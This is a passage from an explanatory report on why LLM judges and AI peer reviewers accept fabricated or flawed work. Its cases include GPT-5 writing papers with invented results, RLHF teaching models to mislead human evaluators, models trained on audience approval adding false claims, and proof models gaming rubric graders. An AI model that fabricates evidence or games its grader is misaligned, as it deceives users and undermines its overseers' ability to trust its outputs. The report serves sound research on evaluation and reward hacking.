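The false statement never appears in the answer, so the checker has nothing to mark as unsupported. One remedy is a list of the points a complete answer must contain, which here would include the two hospitalisation rates. Someone who understands the subject has to write that list for each question. Another remedy is to have the judge state what a reader would conclude and then check that conclusion as an additional claim. Here that claim would fail, but the answer would still score 3/4 if all claims counted equally.

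## Fabricated research papers scored by AI reviewers

Journals and academic conferences choose what to publish through peer review, in which several researchers read, comment on and usually score each submission. Submissions have outgrown the supply of reviewers. AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as for 2025, according to Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Some organisers have responded by trying language models as reviewers. These LLM judges have an unusually hard task, because nobody has a reference answer for a new result, and the text can only describe the experiments that would support it.

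In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with invented results, without running any experiments. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers.

### How the panel scored the papers

GPT-5 generated 25 research topics, invented results for them, drew figures and tables, and wrote complete papers with citations. It used five strategies of presentation, first one at a time and then all together:

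- claiming unusually large improvements over earlier methods
- choosing comparisons that favour the new method
- giving the results an appearance of statistical rigour
- polishing the writing and layout
- including a formal proof with a hidden gap

GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers and received no feedback from them. The papers contained no hidden instructions, so any success came from their visible content. Each reviewer read a paper once, could not run code, and gave an overall score out of 10. The panel's score was the average of the three reviewers' scores.

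To turn scores into decisions, Jiang and colleagues ran the same panel on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the 200 to match the conference's mix of scores and outcomes. A threshold of 7 brought the panel's acceptance rate as close as possible to ICLR's rate of 31.7%. A second threshold, 6.667, was the lowest score for which ICLR had accepted an estimated half or more of the papers scoring at or above it. If reviewers give whole numbers, the average of three moves in steps of a third, so the two thresholds differ by one point from one reviewer.

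With the threshold at 7, the panel accepted 67% of the papers that exaggerated their gains and 52% of those that combined all five strategies. Acceptance rates for the other four strategies, each used alone, ranged from 32% to 53.5%. Lowering the threshold to 6.667 raised acceptance to 82% for exaggerated gains and 69% for all five strategies combined. Even the lowest of these rates is about the same as ICLR's acceptance rate for real submissions, 31.7%.

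The comparison has a margin of error, because 200 papers are a small sample. By the study's own formula, the panel's acceptance rate on such a sample should lie within

√(ln(4/0.05) / (2 × 200)) ≈ 0.105

of its rate on all ICLR submissions, with 95% confidence. The panel might really accept anything from about 21% to 42% of real papers at a threshold of 7. A rate of 67% is well outside that range, while 32% is not distinguishable from ordinary treatment. But ordinary treatment is already a failure here, since a panel that recognised invented results would accept almost none of them.

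Using this panel could raise the share of fabricated work among accepted papers. Suppose 10% of submissions are fabricated papers with exaggerated gains, which pass 67% of the time, and the rest are real papers, which pass 31.7% of the time. Fabricated papers would then make up about 19% of those accepted, compared with about 10% if the conference chose papers at random.

Jiang and colleagues published the study in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The highest acceptance rate is 18% in the proceedings abstract but 82% in the preprint and on the project page. The proceedings abstract may be wrong, since an 82% acceptance rate would mean an 18% rejection rate.

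### Flags that did not lower the score

The AI reviewers did flag some problems. GPT-5 classified each of their comments by whether it raised a concern about integrity. At least one of the three reviewers raised such a concern for 39.5% of the papers with exaggerated gains and 51.7% of those that combined all five strategies. Most of these concerns came from o3, while GPT-4.1 usually raised them for only 2% to 8% of papers.

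A reviewer that raised such a concern often gave the paper a passing score anyway, which Jiang and colleagues call concern-acceptance conflict. o4-mini passed every paper it had flagged in the groups that exaggerated gains, imitated statistical rigour or combined all the strategies, and 50% to 80% of those it had flagged in the other groups. GPT-4.1 passed none of the papers it had flagged in the group that relied on polish, but 33% to 75% of those it had flagged in the other groups. o3 passed 26% to 52% of the papers it had flagged, depending on the group.

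The figures for GPT-4.1 rest on a handful of papers because it flagged so few. Those for o4-mini partly reflect the high scores it gave to most papers, flagged or not. Measuring how much a concern affects the score would require comparing a reviewer's scores for flagged and unflagged papers. The results for o3 are the most informative of the three. It gave failing scores to between half and three quarters of the papers it flagged, which suggests that its concerns may have had some effect on the scores.

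A human reviewer who suspected invented data would normally reject the paper whatever its other merits. An LLM reviewer generates its score as text, just as it generates its comments, so a concern in the comments need not lower the score unless someone builds in a rule that it must. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in LLM judges that compared chat answers. The judges rated each pair of answers on five criteria, including correctness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The five ratings failed to explain about 26% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. Some of this variation is legitimate, because the instructions let judges weigh the criteria differently from question to question, but a poor rating for correctness evidently did not have a fixed effect on the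 verdict.

In other cases the reviewer never mentions the fault. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, compared automatic reviews of papers with and without flaws in their research logic, such as a claim that didn't follow from the results. Across a range of reviewing systems, the flaws had no significant effect on the reviews, so a rule about flagged papers would not have helped.

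### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Conferences use several reviewers partly so that one careless or eccentric reading doesn't decide a paper's fate. Jiang and colleagues proved a bound that expresses this benefit. Let *M* be the number of reviewers, σ² the variance of the random noise in one reviewer's score, and *a* and *b* the lowest and highest possible scores. Let γ be the distance between the acceptance threshold and the panel's mean score, meaning the average the panel would approach if it reviewed the same paper again and again. If the reviewers' noise is independent, the chance of a wrong decision is at most

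exp(−*M*γ² / (2σ² + ⅔(*b* − *a*)γ)).

With scores from 1 to 10, σ = 1 and γ = 1, the upper bound on the error rate is 69% for three reviewers and about 2% for thirty. Simulated panels made far fewer errors than the bound allows, but their error rate also fell quickly as reviewers were added.

However, a decision is wrong here if it differs from the one the panel's mean score would give. The formula has no term for the score the paper deserves. If every reviewer overrates a fabricated paper, the mean score is too high, and a larger panel only makes the decision more likely to match it.

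Suppose a fabricated paper deserves a 3, but each reviewer's score for it is normally distributed with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 7.

| Number of reviewers | Chance that the panel rejects the paper |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 9 | 0.1% |

A single reviewer has a 16% chance of rejecting the paper because of a randomly low score. Averaging nine reviewers' scores reduces the random variation but not the five-point error they share, so the panel accepts the paper almost every time. Under the bound's definition, the chance rejections count as mistakes.

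Averaging the scores would work if the reviewers made different errors. If one of three reviewers gave the paper an 8 and the other two gave it the 3 it deserved, the average would be 4.7 and the panel would reject it. A panel therefore helps less the more its members share the same errors.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, provide figures that bear on this. Scores from different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. If all AI reviewers were alike in these respects, the average of *M* of them would have a correlation with the human scores of

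0.15 / √(0.49 + 0.51/*M*).

Three AI reviewers would reach 0.18, and an unlimited number would reach only 0.21. Averaging more AI reviewers doesn't remove the tendencies they share with each other but not with human reviewers.

Human scores are noisy too, so a low correlation with them doesn't prove that the AI reviewers are wrong. In experiments at the NeurIPS conference in 2014 and 2021, two committees reviewed the same papers, and one rejected about half of those that the other accepted. Part of the agreement among AI reviewers may also reflect real quality. Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors partly cancel out because reviewers have different expertise, while models trained on similar data are likely to make the same errors.

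They also raised AI reviewers' scores by having a language model rewrite real ICLR 2026 papers without any new experiments. The model received each paper's source file and an AI review of it. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, with 60 papers in each, the rewrites raised the average score by 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Each rewrite cost about $0.25. The edits were mostly stylistic, although some added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. Scores tended to rise whether the reviewer was GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the three share some preferences about style. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, a July 2026 Science News report, also complains that AI reviewers give uniform feedback and that authors can inflate their scores.

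Baumann and colleagues also examined the reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A detector classified about 21% of these reviews as fully AI-generated. Among the 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, an accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one about 82% of the time using human scores and about 71% of the time using AI scores. The comparison somewhat favours human reviewers, because the conference's decisions depended partly on their scores.

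AI reviewers built on models from different companies can still give correlated scores. For Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference where AI systems were the main authors, the organisers built three reviewers from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.48 between the reviewers' scores, almost the same as in the later study. The reviewers differed in severity, however, with GPT-5 giving an average of 2.30 on a scale of 1 to 6 and Gemini 4.23.

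The AI panel at Agents4Science scored 253 papers, and human experts then reviewed the 79 that averaged at least 4. The experts' scores differed from GPT-5's by 0.91 points on average and from Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the paper's human reviewer suspected that the authors had shown only their positive results. The experts did not see the 174 papers that the panel rejected, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the panel rejected good work. *BadScientist* won the conference's best paper award.

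### Asking reviewers to check for fabrication

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the reviewers wrote their usual review but also had to state whether each paper was fabricated and quote evidence. The share of papers about which at least one reviewer raised an integrity concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%. But the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44% at a threshold of 7 and from 37% to 58% at a threshold of 6.667.

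These rates cover real papers as well as fabricated ones. Half of the 100 papers in the test set were real ICLR submissions, and the acceptance rates fit the full set, since 37% of 50 is not a whole number. The additional acceptances may therefore include real papers, and some of the concerns were false alarms.

The two concern rates may not cover the same papers, so the size of the increase is uncertain. A rate of 57.3% is impossible with exactly 100 papers but matches 51 out of 89. The original rates for o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 (50.6%, 12.4% and 4.5%) also match counts out of 89.

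The starting acceptance rate of 28% is also lower than expected from the main experiment. If real papers passed about 32% of the time and fabricated ones about 48%, roughly the average across the six set-ups, the panel should have accepted about 40 of the 100. Part of the rise to 44% may therefore reflect an unusually low starting point. There is still no sign that asking for an integrity check made the reviewers stricter.

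In the second remedy, the reviewers only classified papers as fabricated or not, without also reviewing them. The table compares this with the combined task. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Reviewer and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review and detection | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3, detection only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini, review and detection | 0% | 8% | 46% |
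| o4-mini, detection only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, review and detection | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, detection only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

Only o3 did clearly better than guessing at detecting fabrication, and only when it also wrote a review. When its only task was to look for fabrication, it flagged nearly every paper.

The wording of the prompts may have contributed to these results, since the reviewers were told to look for signs of AI-generated content, which are not the same as signs of invented results. An honest author may use a language model to improve the writing, and a person can make up data without one. A reviewer that looks for the style of AI writing will tend to flag the honest author and pass the one who made up data.

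### Making a flag block acceptance

Because concerns had so little influence on scores, Jiang and colleagues recommend barring conferences from accepting a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. A program can enforce this rule no matter how high the AI reviewer scores the paper.

The published rates allow a rough estimate of the rule's effect. The panel accepted 67% of the papers with exaggerated gains and flagged 39.5% of them. If as many flags as possible fell on accepted papers, blocking flagged papers would reduce acceptance to 27.5%. If as many as possible fell on rejected papers, acceptance would still be 60.5%. For papers that combined all five strategies, the range is from almost zero to 48%. The rule could therefore stop many fabricated papers, but only if the reviewers flag them.

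False alarms make the rule burdensome. In its best result, o3 flagged 81.6% of fabricated papers and 44.9% of real ones. If 50 of 1,000 submissions were fabricated, o3 would flag about 41 of them at those rates, along with about 427 genuine papers. Senior reviewers would have to examine nearly half of all submissions, and more than nine in ten of the papers they examined would be genuine.

Blocking is more practical when people can verify the flag quickly, as with a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Agents4Science used a program that searched the web for every cited title and posted a warning where it found no match. The organisers estimated that only about 44% of submissions had no suspect references. ACL's *Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References* describes rejecting such submissions without completing their review. ACL also found citations to non-existent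 literature in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference.

A failed search for a cited work can mean that the database is incomplete or the title is misspelt, so someone still has to check each case. The test also catches only authors who didn't check their own references, and it misses fabricated papers that cite real work throughout.

### Human reviewers, newer models and access to code

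*BadScientist* had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have rejected the papers that the AI panel accepted. Human reviewers certainly miss some fabrication. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference among those published at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. More than 100 of them were main-conference or Findings papers at one conference, EMNLP 2025. But human reviewers seldom look up every reference, and they might be more alert to implausible results. A fair comparison would give experts the same fabricated papers, mixed with real ones, and count how many of the fabricated ones they accepted.

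The reviewers in *BadScientist* also worked from the paper alone, and OpenAI has since replaced all three models. More elaborate systems do better at finding errors. At AAAI-26, all 22,977 papers that reached full review received an AI review and at least two human ones. The AI system examined each paper in five stages, using a code interpreter to check mathematics and evaluations and a web search to find related work. It then criticised and revised its own draft. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so people had to decide how much each criticism mattered.

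Biswas and colleagues tested the system by planting 783 errors, each in a version of a published paper. Its reviews identified 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. For correctness errors, the rates were 76% and 61%. The stage that assessed significance caught 53% of significance errors, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%. Planted errors are probably easier to find than fabrication because they tend to conflict with the rest of a real paper, while GPT-5 could make its invented results agree with each other.

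Conference participants found the AI reviews useful, by 54% to 20%, and rated them above human reviews for spotting technical errors. However, they also judged the AI reviews more likely to contain errors and to exaggerate minor problems. Almost half of the reviewers and committee members agreed that the AI review had overlooked something a person would probably have caught. These answers came from volunteers, who may not be typical.

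Newer models' individual criticisms of papers do well when experts check them. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the best-rated human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human had raised.

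The criticisms of two AI reviewers still overlapped by 21%, against 3% for two human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer would probably add less than a second person. All 82 papers were real and later published, so the study measures how well these models criticise genuine research, not how often they would pass an invented study.

Kim and colleagues gave their reviewers access to each paper's supplementary files and, for 74% of papers, its source code. One AI reviewer found that a chemistry program passed a matrix to a standard solver without checking whether the solver could handle it, and reported that a small reproduction of the code crashed on a matrix the solver couldn't handle. The reviewers in *BadScientist* could not run this kind of check. If a conference required working code and raw data, a fabricator would also have to invent both and make sure the code produced the paper's numbers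 when someone else ran it.

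## Models trained on the approval of an audience or a grader

GPT-5 wrote the fabricated papers in *BadScientist* without seeing any reviewer's score. During training, however, AI developers routinely score a model's outputs and adjust the model to produce more of what scored well. An evaluator's mistake then does more harm than letting one falsehood through, because the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever the evaluator wrongly scored highly.

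### How a score becomes a reward

This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, repeats a short cycle. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and an evaluator scores each one. A program then adjusts the model so that outputs with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. One common method measures the distance from the average in standard deviations:

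advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose a user asks whether a supplement improves memory. A grader gives 6 out of 10 to an answer that accurately describes the trials as small and inconclusive, and 8 to one that cites an invented trial in which 2,400 people improved by 31%. The average is 7 and the standard deviation is 1, so the true answer has an advantage of −1 and the false one +1. The training update makes the false answer more likely, even if the developer wants honest answers and the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

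If the scores had been 6.0 and 6.2, the advantages would still have been −1 and +1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A grader that scores the falsehood only slightly higher can therefore shift the model toward it as much as one that scores it far higher.

A simpler method keeps the winner of each pair of outputs and trains the model to imitate the winners. If a share *q* of outputs are false, and a falsehood beats a truth in a share *w* of the pairs that contain one of each, the false share among the winners is

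*q* + *q*(1 − *q*)(2*w* − 1).

Suppose a grader picks the better output from each of many random pairs, and a model is trained on the winners. The share of false outputs grows whenever false outputs win more than half of their pairings with true ones. If 10% of outputs are false at the start and they win 60% of these mixed pairs, the false share is 11.8% after one round and passes 50% in the twelfth, assuming that the model reproduces the winners' false share exactly and the win rate stays the same. If true outputs win 60% of the mixed pairs instead, the false share shrinks toward zero.

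Reward hacking is a form of Goodhart's law in which training raises the score while the quality it stands for falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this precise by splitting accepted outputs into correct and wrong ones. Suppose the share of outputs accepted rises from 60% to 70%. If correct outputs rose from 50% to 52% and accepted wrong ones from 10% to 18%, the model produces more convincing errors but is also right more often. If correct outputs fell to 45% and accepted wrong ones rose to 25%, the model has hacked its reward. A developer who watches only the score can't tell these cases apart, because it is 70% in both.

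### Competing for simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media. They used Amazon descriptions of electronics for sales, biographies of political candidates for elections, and news articles for social media, with 1,024 real items for training and another 1,024 for testing in each setting. The models wrote a sales pitch, campaign statement or post about each item, with instructions to stay faithful to it.

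GPT-4o-mini played the audience by taking on 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written beforehand. Text feedback did the same but also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts, which might teach it which parts of a message had worked.

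The win rates compare each trained model with its untrained version, so 50% means no gain. GPT-4o flagged messages that misrepresented the product in one setting and messages that contained disinformation in the other two.

| Setting and model | Win rate: rejection fine-tuning | Win rate: text feedback | Flagged before training | Flagged: rejection fine-tuning | Flagged: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
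| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Approval rose in every row, and flagged content rose in every row except the last. Populist language also became more common in campaign statements, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 24% or 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common.

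The abstract reports these changes as relative increases, which makes small counts look dramatic. The 188.6% rise it reports in social media disinformation is an increase in Qwen's flagged posts from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. Across both models and both training methods, the flagged share of posts rose from 4.7% to 5.2%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback.

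False content can explain only a little of the approval these models gained. Text feedback raised Llama's sales win rate by 5.9 percentage points but the flagged share of its pitches by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional flagged pitch had raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, that would account for less than 0.2 points of the gain. The models probably won mostly through livelier writing. Training reinforces a winning message as a whole, so invented details can become more common even if they didn't help the message win.

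### The labels and the audience

For the disinformation label, GPT-4o checked only whether a message introduced numbers that were not in the source. One post gave 80 deaths for a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, where the article gave at least 78. This test misses false statements that contain no numbers, and it flags true numbers if they aren't in the source. The sales label had a similar problem. El and Zou's example of misrepresentation is a pitch for a watch case that mentions silicone, although the product description doesn't. The case may well be silicone, so the claim is unsupported but not necessarily false.

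People checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 88. The check covered only about ten unflagged messages for each label, too few to show how much deception GPT-4o missed. If 5% of the unflagged pitches were deceptive, a sample of ten would contain none about 60% of the time. Still, GPT-4o had the source to compare with, which usually makes LLM judges more accurate. Errors that affect trained and untrained models equally wouldn't create a rise, but the comparison would mislead if training changed the style of the messages and the labels partly responded to style.

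The simulated audience is a more serious limitation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Approval rose as before. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. The link between approval and false content therefore depends on who is judging, even among simulated people.

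El and Zou also asked real people to choose between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. The trained model won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. Their significance test treats the choices as independent, but 38 people made all of them, so it overstates how certain the result is. The result is still good evidence that real people also prefer the trained model's pitches, but it doesn't show that they liked the false ones in particular. Real customers can also return a product that doesn't match its description, and a model trained on returns as well as sales might learn something different.

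### Human approval of wrong answers

In an earlier experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) used human evaluators and questions with known answers to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chatbots on approval. In RLHF, developers collect human ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model.

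In the question-answering task, Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences about chatbot responses. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

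Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Evaluator errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
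| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models were barely more accurate after training. In programming, approval and evaluator errors both rose by about 14 points. If accuracy had stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals would have gone to wrong programs. The same calculation for the first row implies that evaluators approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

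After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less when arguing for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

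As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less. This is strong evidence that the original reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Even before the models received this training, the evaluators' error rate on the questions was above 40%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. People with more time or better tools would probably have been misled less often. Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current chatbots would affect their users.

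Misleading answers of this kind may also be hard to detect from a model's internal activity. One method that reads this activity had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the programs from Wen and colleagues' model.

### Checklists that reward coverage

Many developers now train models on rewards from LLM judges that use checklists, which are cheaper than human ratings and more specific than a single overall score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and compared both with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 that was not used in training.

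Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the model's newly credited checklist points that the whole panel rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that its training score did not reflect.

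However, the strong grader did not solve the problem. In medicine, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91 on the same scale.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the checklists. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% covered errors and other faults. On a checklist with a similar balance, with nine points for topics and one for accuracy, an accurate answer that covers four topics would score 5 out of 10, while an answer that mentions all nine but makes several mistakes would score 9. Once an answer has lost the accuracy point, further mistakes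 don't lower its score.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers didn't rebalance the checklists and train again. They also ran each configuration only once, and the judges without a checklist were still LLMs. But all four runs showed the same preference for the untrained model. The strong grader roughly halved the loss of quality in medicine, though even a better grader can't penalise a fault that the checklist leaves out.

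### MaxProof and its rebuilt grader

Mathematical proofs are hard for LLMs to grade because one false step can ruin an otherwise good argument. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax trained a model to write proofs. In an earlier attempt, a single LLM judge compared each proof with a marking scheme derived from a reference solution. The training scores rose for several hundred rounds, and the company initially took this for progress.

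The model had learned what earned high scores from the judge. Its proofs grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000, which gave them more chances to match the marking scheme. Most came to follow one template, with numbered steps and a "Verification" section, whether or not it suited the problem. At the hard points, they often had "it can be shown" in place of an argument. *MaxProof*, MiniMax's post on the project, reports that the share of proofs with a high training score but a low score from an independent grader rose from 2.9% to 8.0%.

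Chen and colleagues had an "expert judge", apparently another language model, review 30 proofs with perfect scores from late in the run. It rated 17% correct, 50% partly correct and 33% wrong. It gave them an average score of 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.99 from the training grader.

These percentages are approximate, since the expert judge made mistakes too. One of its published verdicts concerns a 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problem, which starts with one coin in each of six boxes and asks whether certain moves can produce an enormous number of coins in the last box. The model answered yes but asserted the crucial step without proving it, so a low mark was fair. But the judge gave the correct answer as no, on the false grounds that a weighted count of the coins (with weights 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32) never changes modulo 2011. The rules allow taking one coin from the first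 box and adding two to the second, which changes the count from 63 to 66. The correct answer is yes, but Chen and colleagues, who were auditing a grader for accepting plausible falsehoods, repeat the judge's no in their discussion.

For its next model, M3, MiniMax rebuilt the grader in four layers:

1. Simple rules give zero to proofs that are empty, repetitive or too long.
2. A language model rewrites each remaining proof in a standard format, so that the template earns nothing.
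3. Three judges score the proof. Two use the marking scheme, and one looks for errors without it.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

Taking the lowest score means a bad proof must fool all three judges. If each judge accepted 20% of bad proofs and 90% of good ones, and their errors were independent, together they would accept 0.8% of the bad proofs and 73% of the good ones. MiniMax was willing to lose some good proofs because rejecting one wastes a single sample, while rewarding a bad proof teaches the model to write more like it. The training program also ignored any group of proofs with nearly equal scores, because the advantage formula would have magnified small grading errors.

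*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes an even stricter rule, under which a proof passes only if one grader accepts it in all eight checks. Repeated checks catch errors that the grader detects only sometimes but, like averaging, do nothing about errors it always misses.

M3 scored 27 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems and 26 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems. MiniMax then had the model write 32 proofs per problem, criticise and revise the best ones for up to ten rounds, and choose one. This raised the scores to 35 and 36, above the gold-medal threshold in both contests. In an expert review, all nine final proofs with full marks were judged complete and correct.

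These results don't isolate the effect of the new grader, because MiniMax also changed the model, and the last eight to ten points came from the search. The review of final proofs is better evidence that false acceptances had become rare, though nine proofs are a small sample. Style still affected the outcome on one problem, where the search had found a proof worth 6 out of 7 but M3, when comparing the candidates, selected one worth 2 for its style.

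Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found a similar weakness when they trained the graders themselves. The graders got better at marking proofs but no better at picking out correct final answers, which suggests that they often rewarded style or procedure over valid mathematics. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, ranks LLM graders like MaxProof's, whose accuracy people can test but not guarantee, below checks that a computer can execute.

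### When training on a score improves truthfulness

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a check used as a reward. The check must accept only true claims, require far fewer resources than producing a claim, and give a model trained against it no systematic way to get rewarded for false claims. The paper finds such checks only in formal areas, such as proof-checking software, program execution and games with fixed rules.

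Running a program is not enough to show that it is correct. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass two easy tests with wrong code. They judged true correctness by a full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, and training on the full set improved the model.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a favourable case, in which a model had to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements and a separate program for each statement checked whether its answer worked. A person with graduate training reviewed 177 answers. Of the 101 that the programs had accepted, 99 were valid, and the audit found no sign of reward hacking. Because the sample is small, the true share of invalid answers among those accepted could be as high as about 7%.

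*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests the opposite case, with graders that were deliberately too lenient. An exact program also scored every output, so the true reward was always known. In every repetition, training on a lenient grader gave a lower true reward than training on the exact program's scores, and the difference was significant in most repetitions.

An imperfect score can still be useful if its errors are random. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulated choosing the best of 4,096 candidates by a score that had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Choosing this way achieved half the improvement a perfect score would have given. A judge that consistently overrates long proofs is more dangerous than one that errs at random, because a model can learn to exploit only the consistent error.

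The reward must also be lower for a false answer than for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, the model does best by always guessing, even with a perfect grader. If a wrong answer loses 4 points instead, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 0.8. The same threshold applies to publishing a claim when a falsehood does four times as much harm as a truth does good.

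Because a model's outputs change during training, developers need to keep scoring new ones with a measure the model isn't trained on, and to stop when that measure and the training score diverge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that takes less effort to check. They had the model write answers with the checklist in its prompt, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the checklist. In all four runs, this likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

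Finally, the model has to produce some true answers for the score to reward. On the hardest problem of the 2025 IMO, none of M3's proofs earned a point in ten rounds of search, so even a perfect grader would have had no better proof to reward. On questions that no program can check, developers can give evaluators more time and better sources, or try peer prediction, which rewards an answer for how well it helps predict other answers.

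## Peer prediction: scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules for questions whose answers nobody can check. A program puts the same question to several people or models and scores each answer by how well it helps predict the others. The program doesn't need the correct answer, so an operator could use peer prediction where LLM judges have no reference answer and human raters are easy to mislead.

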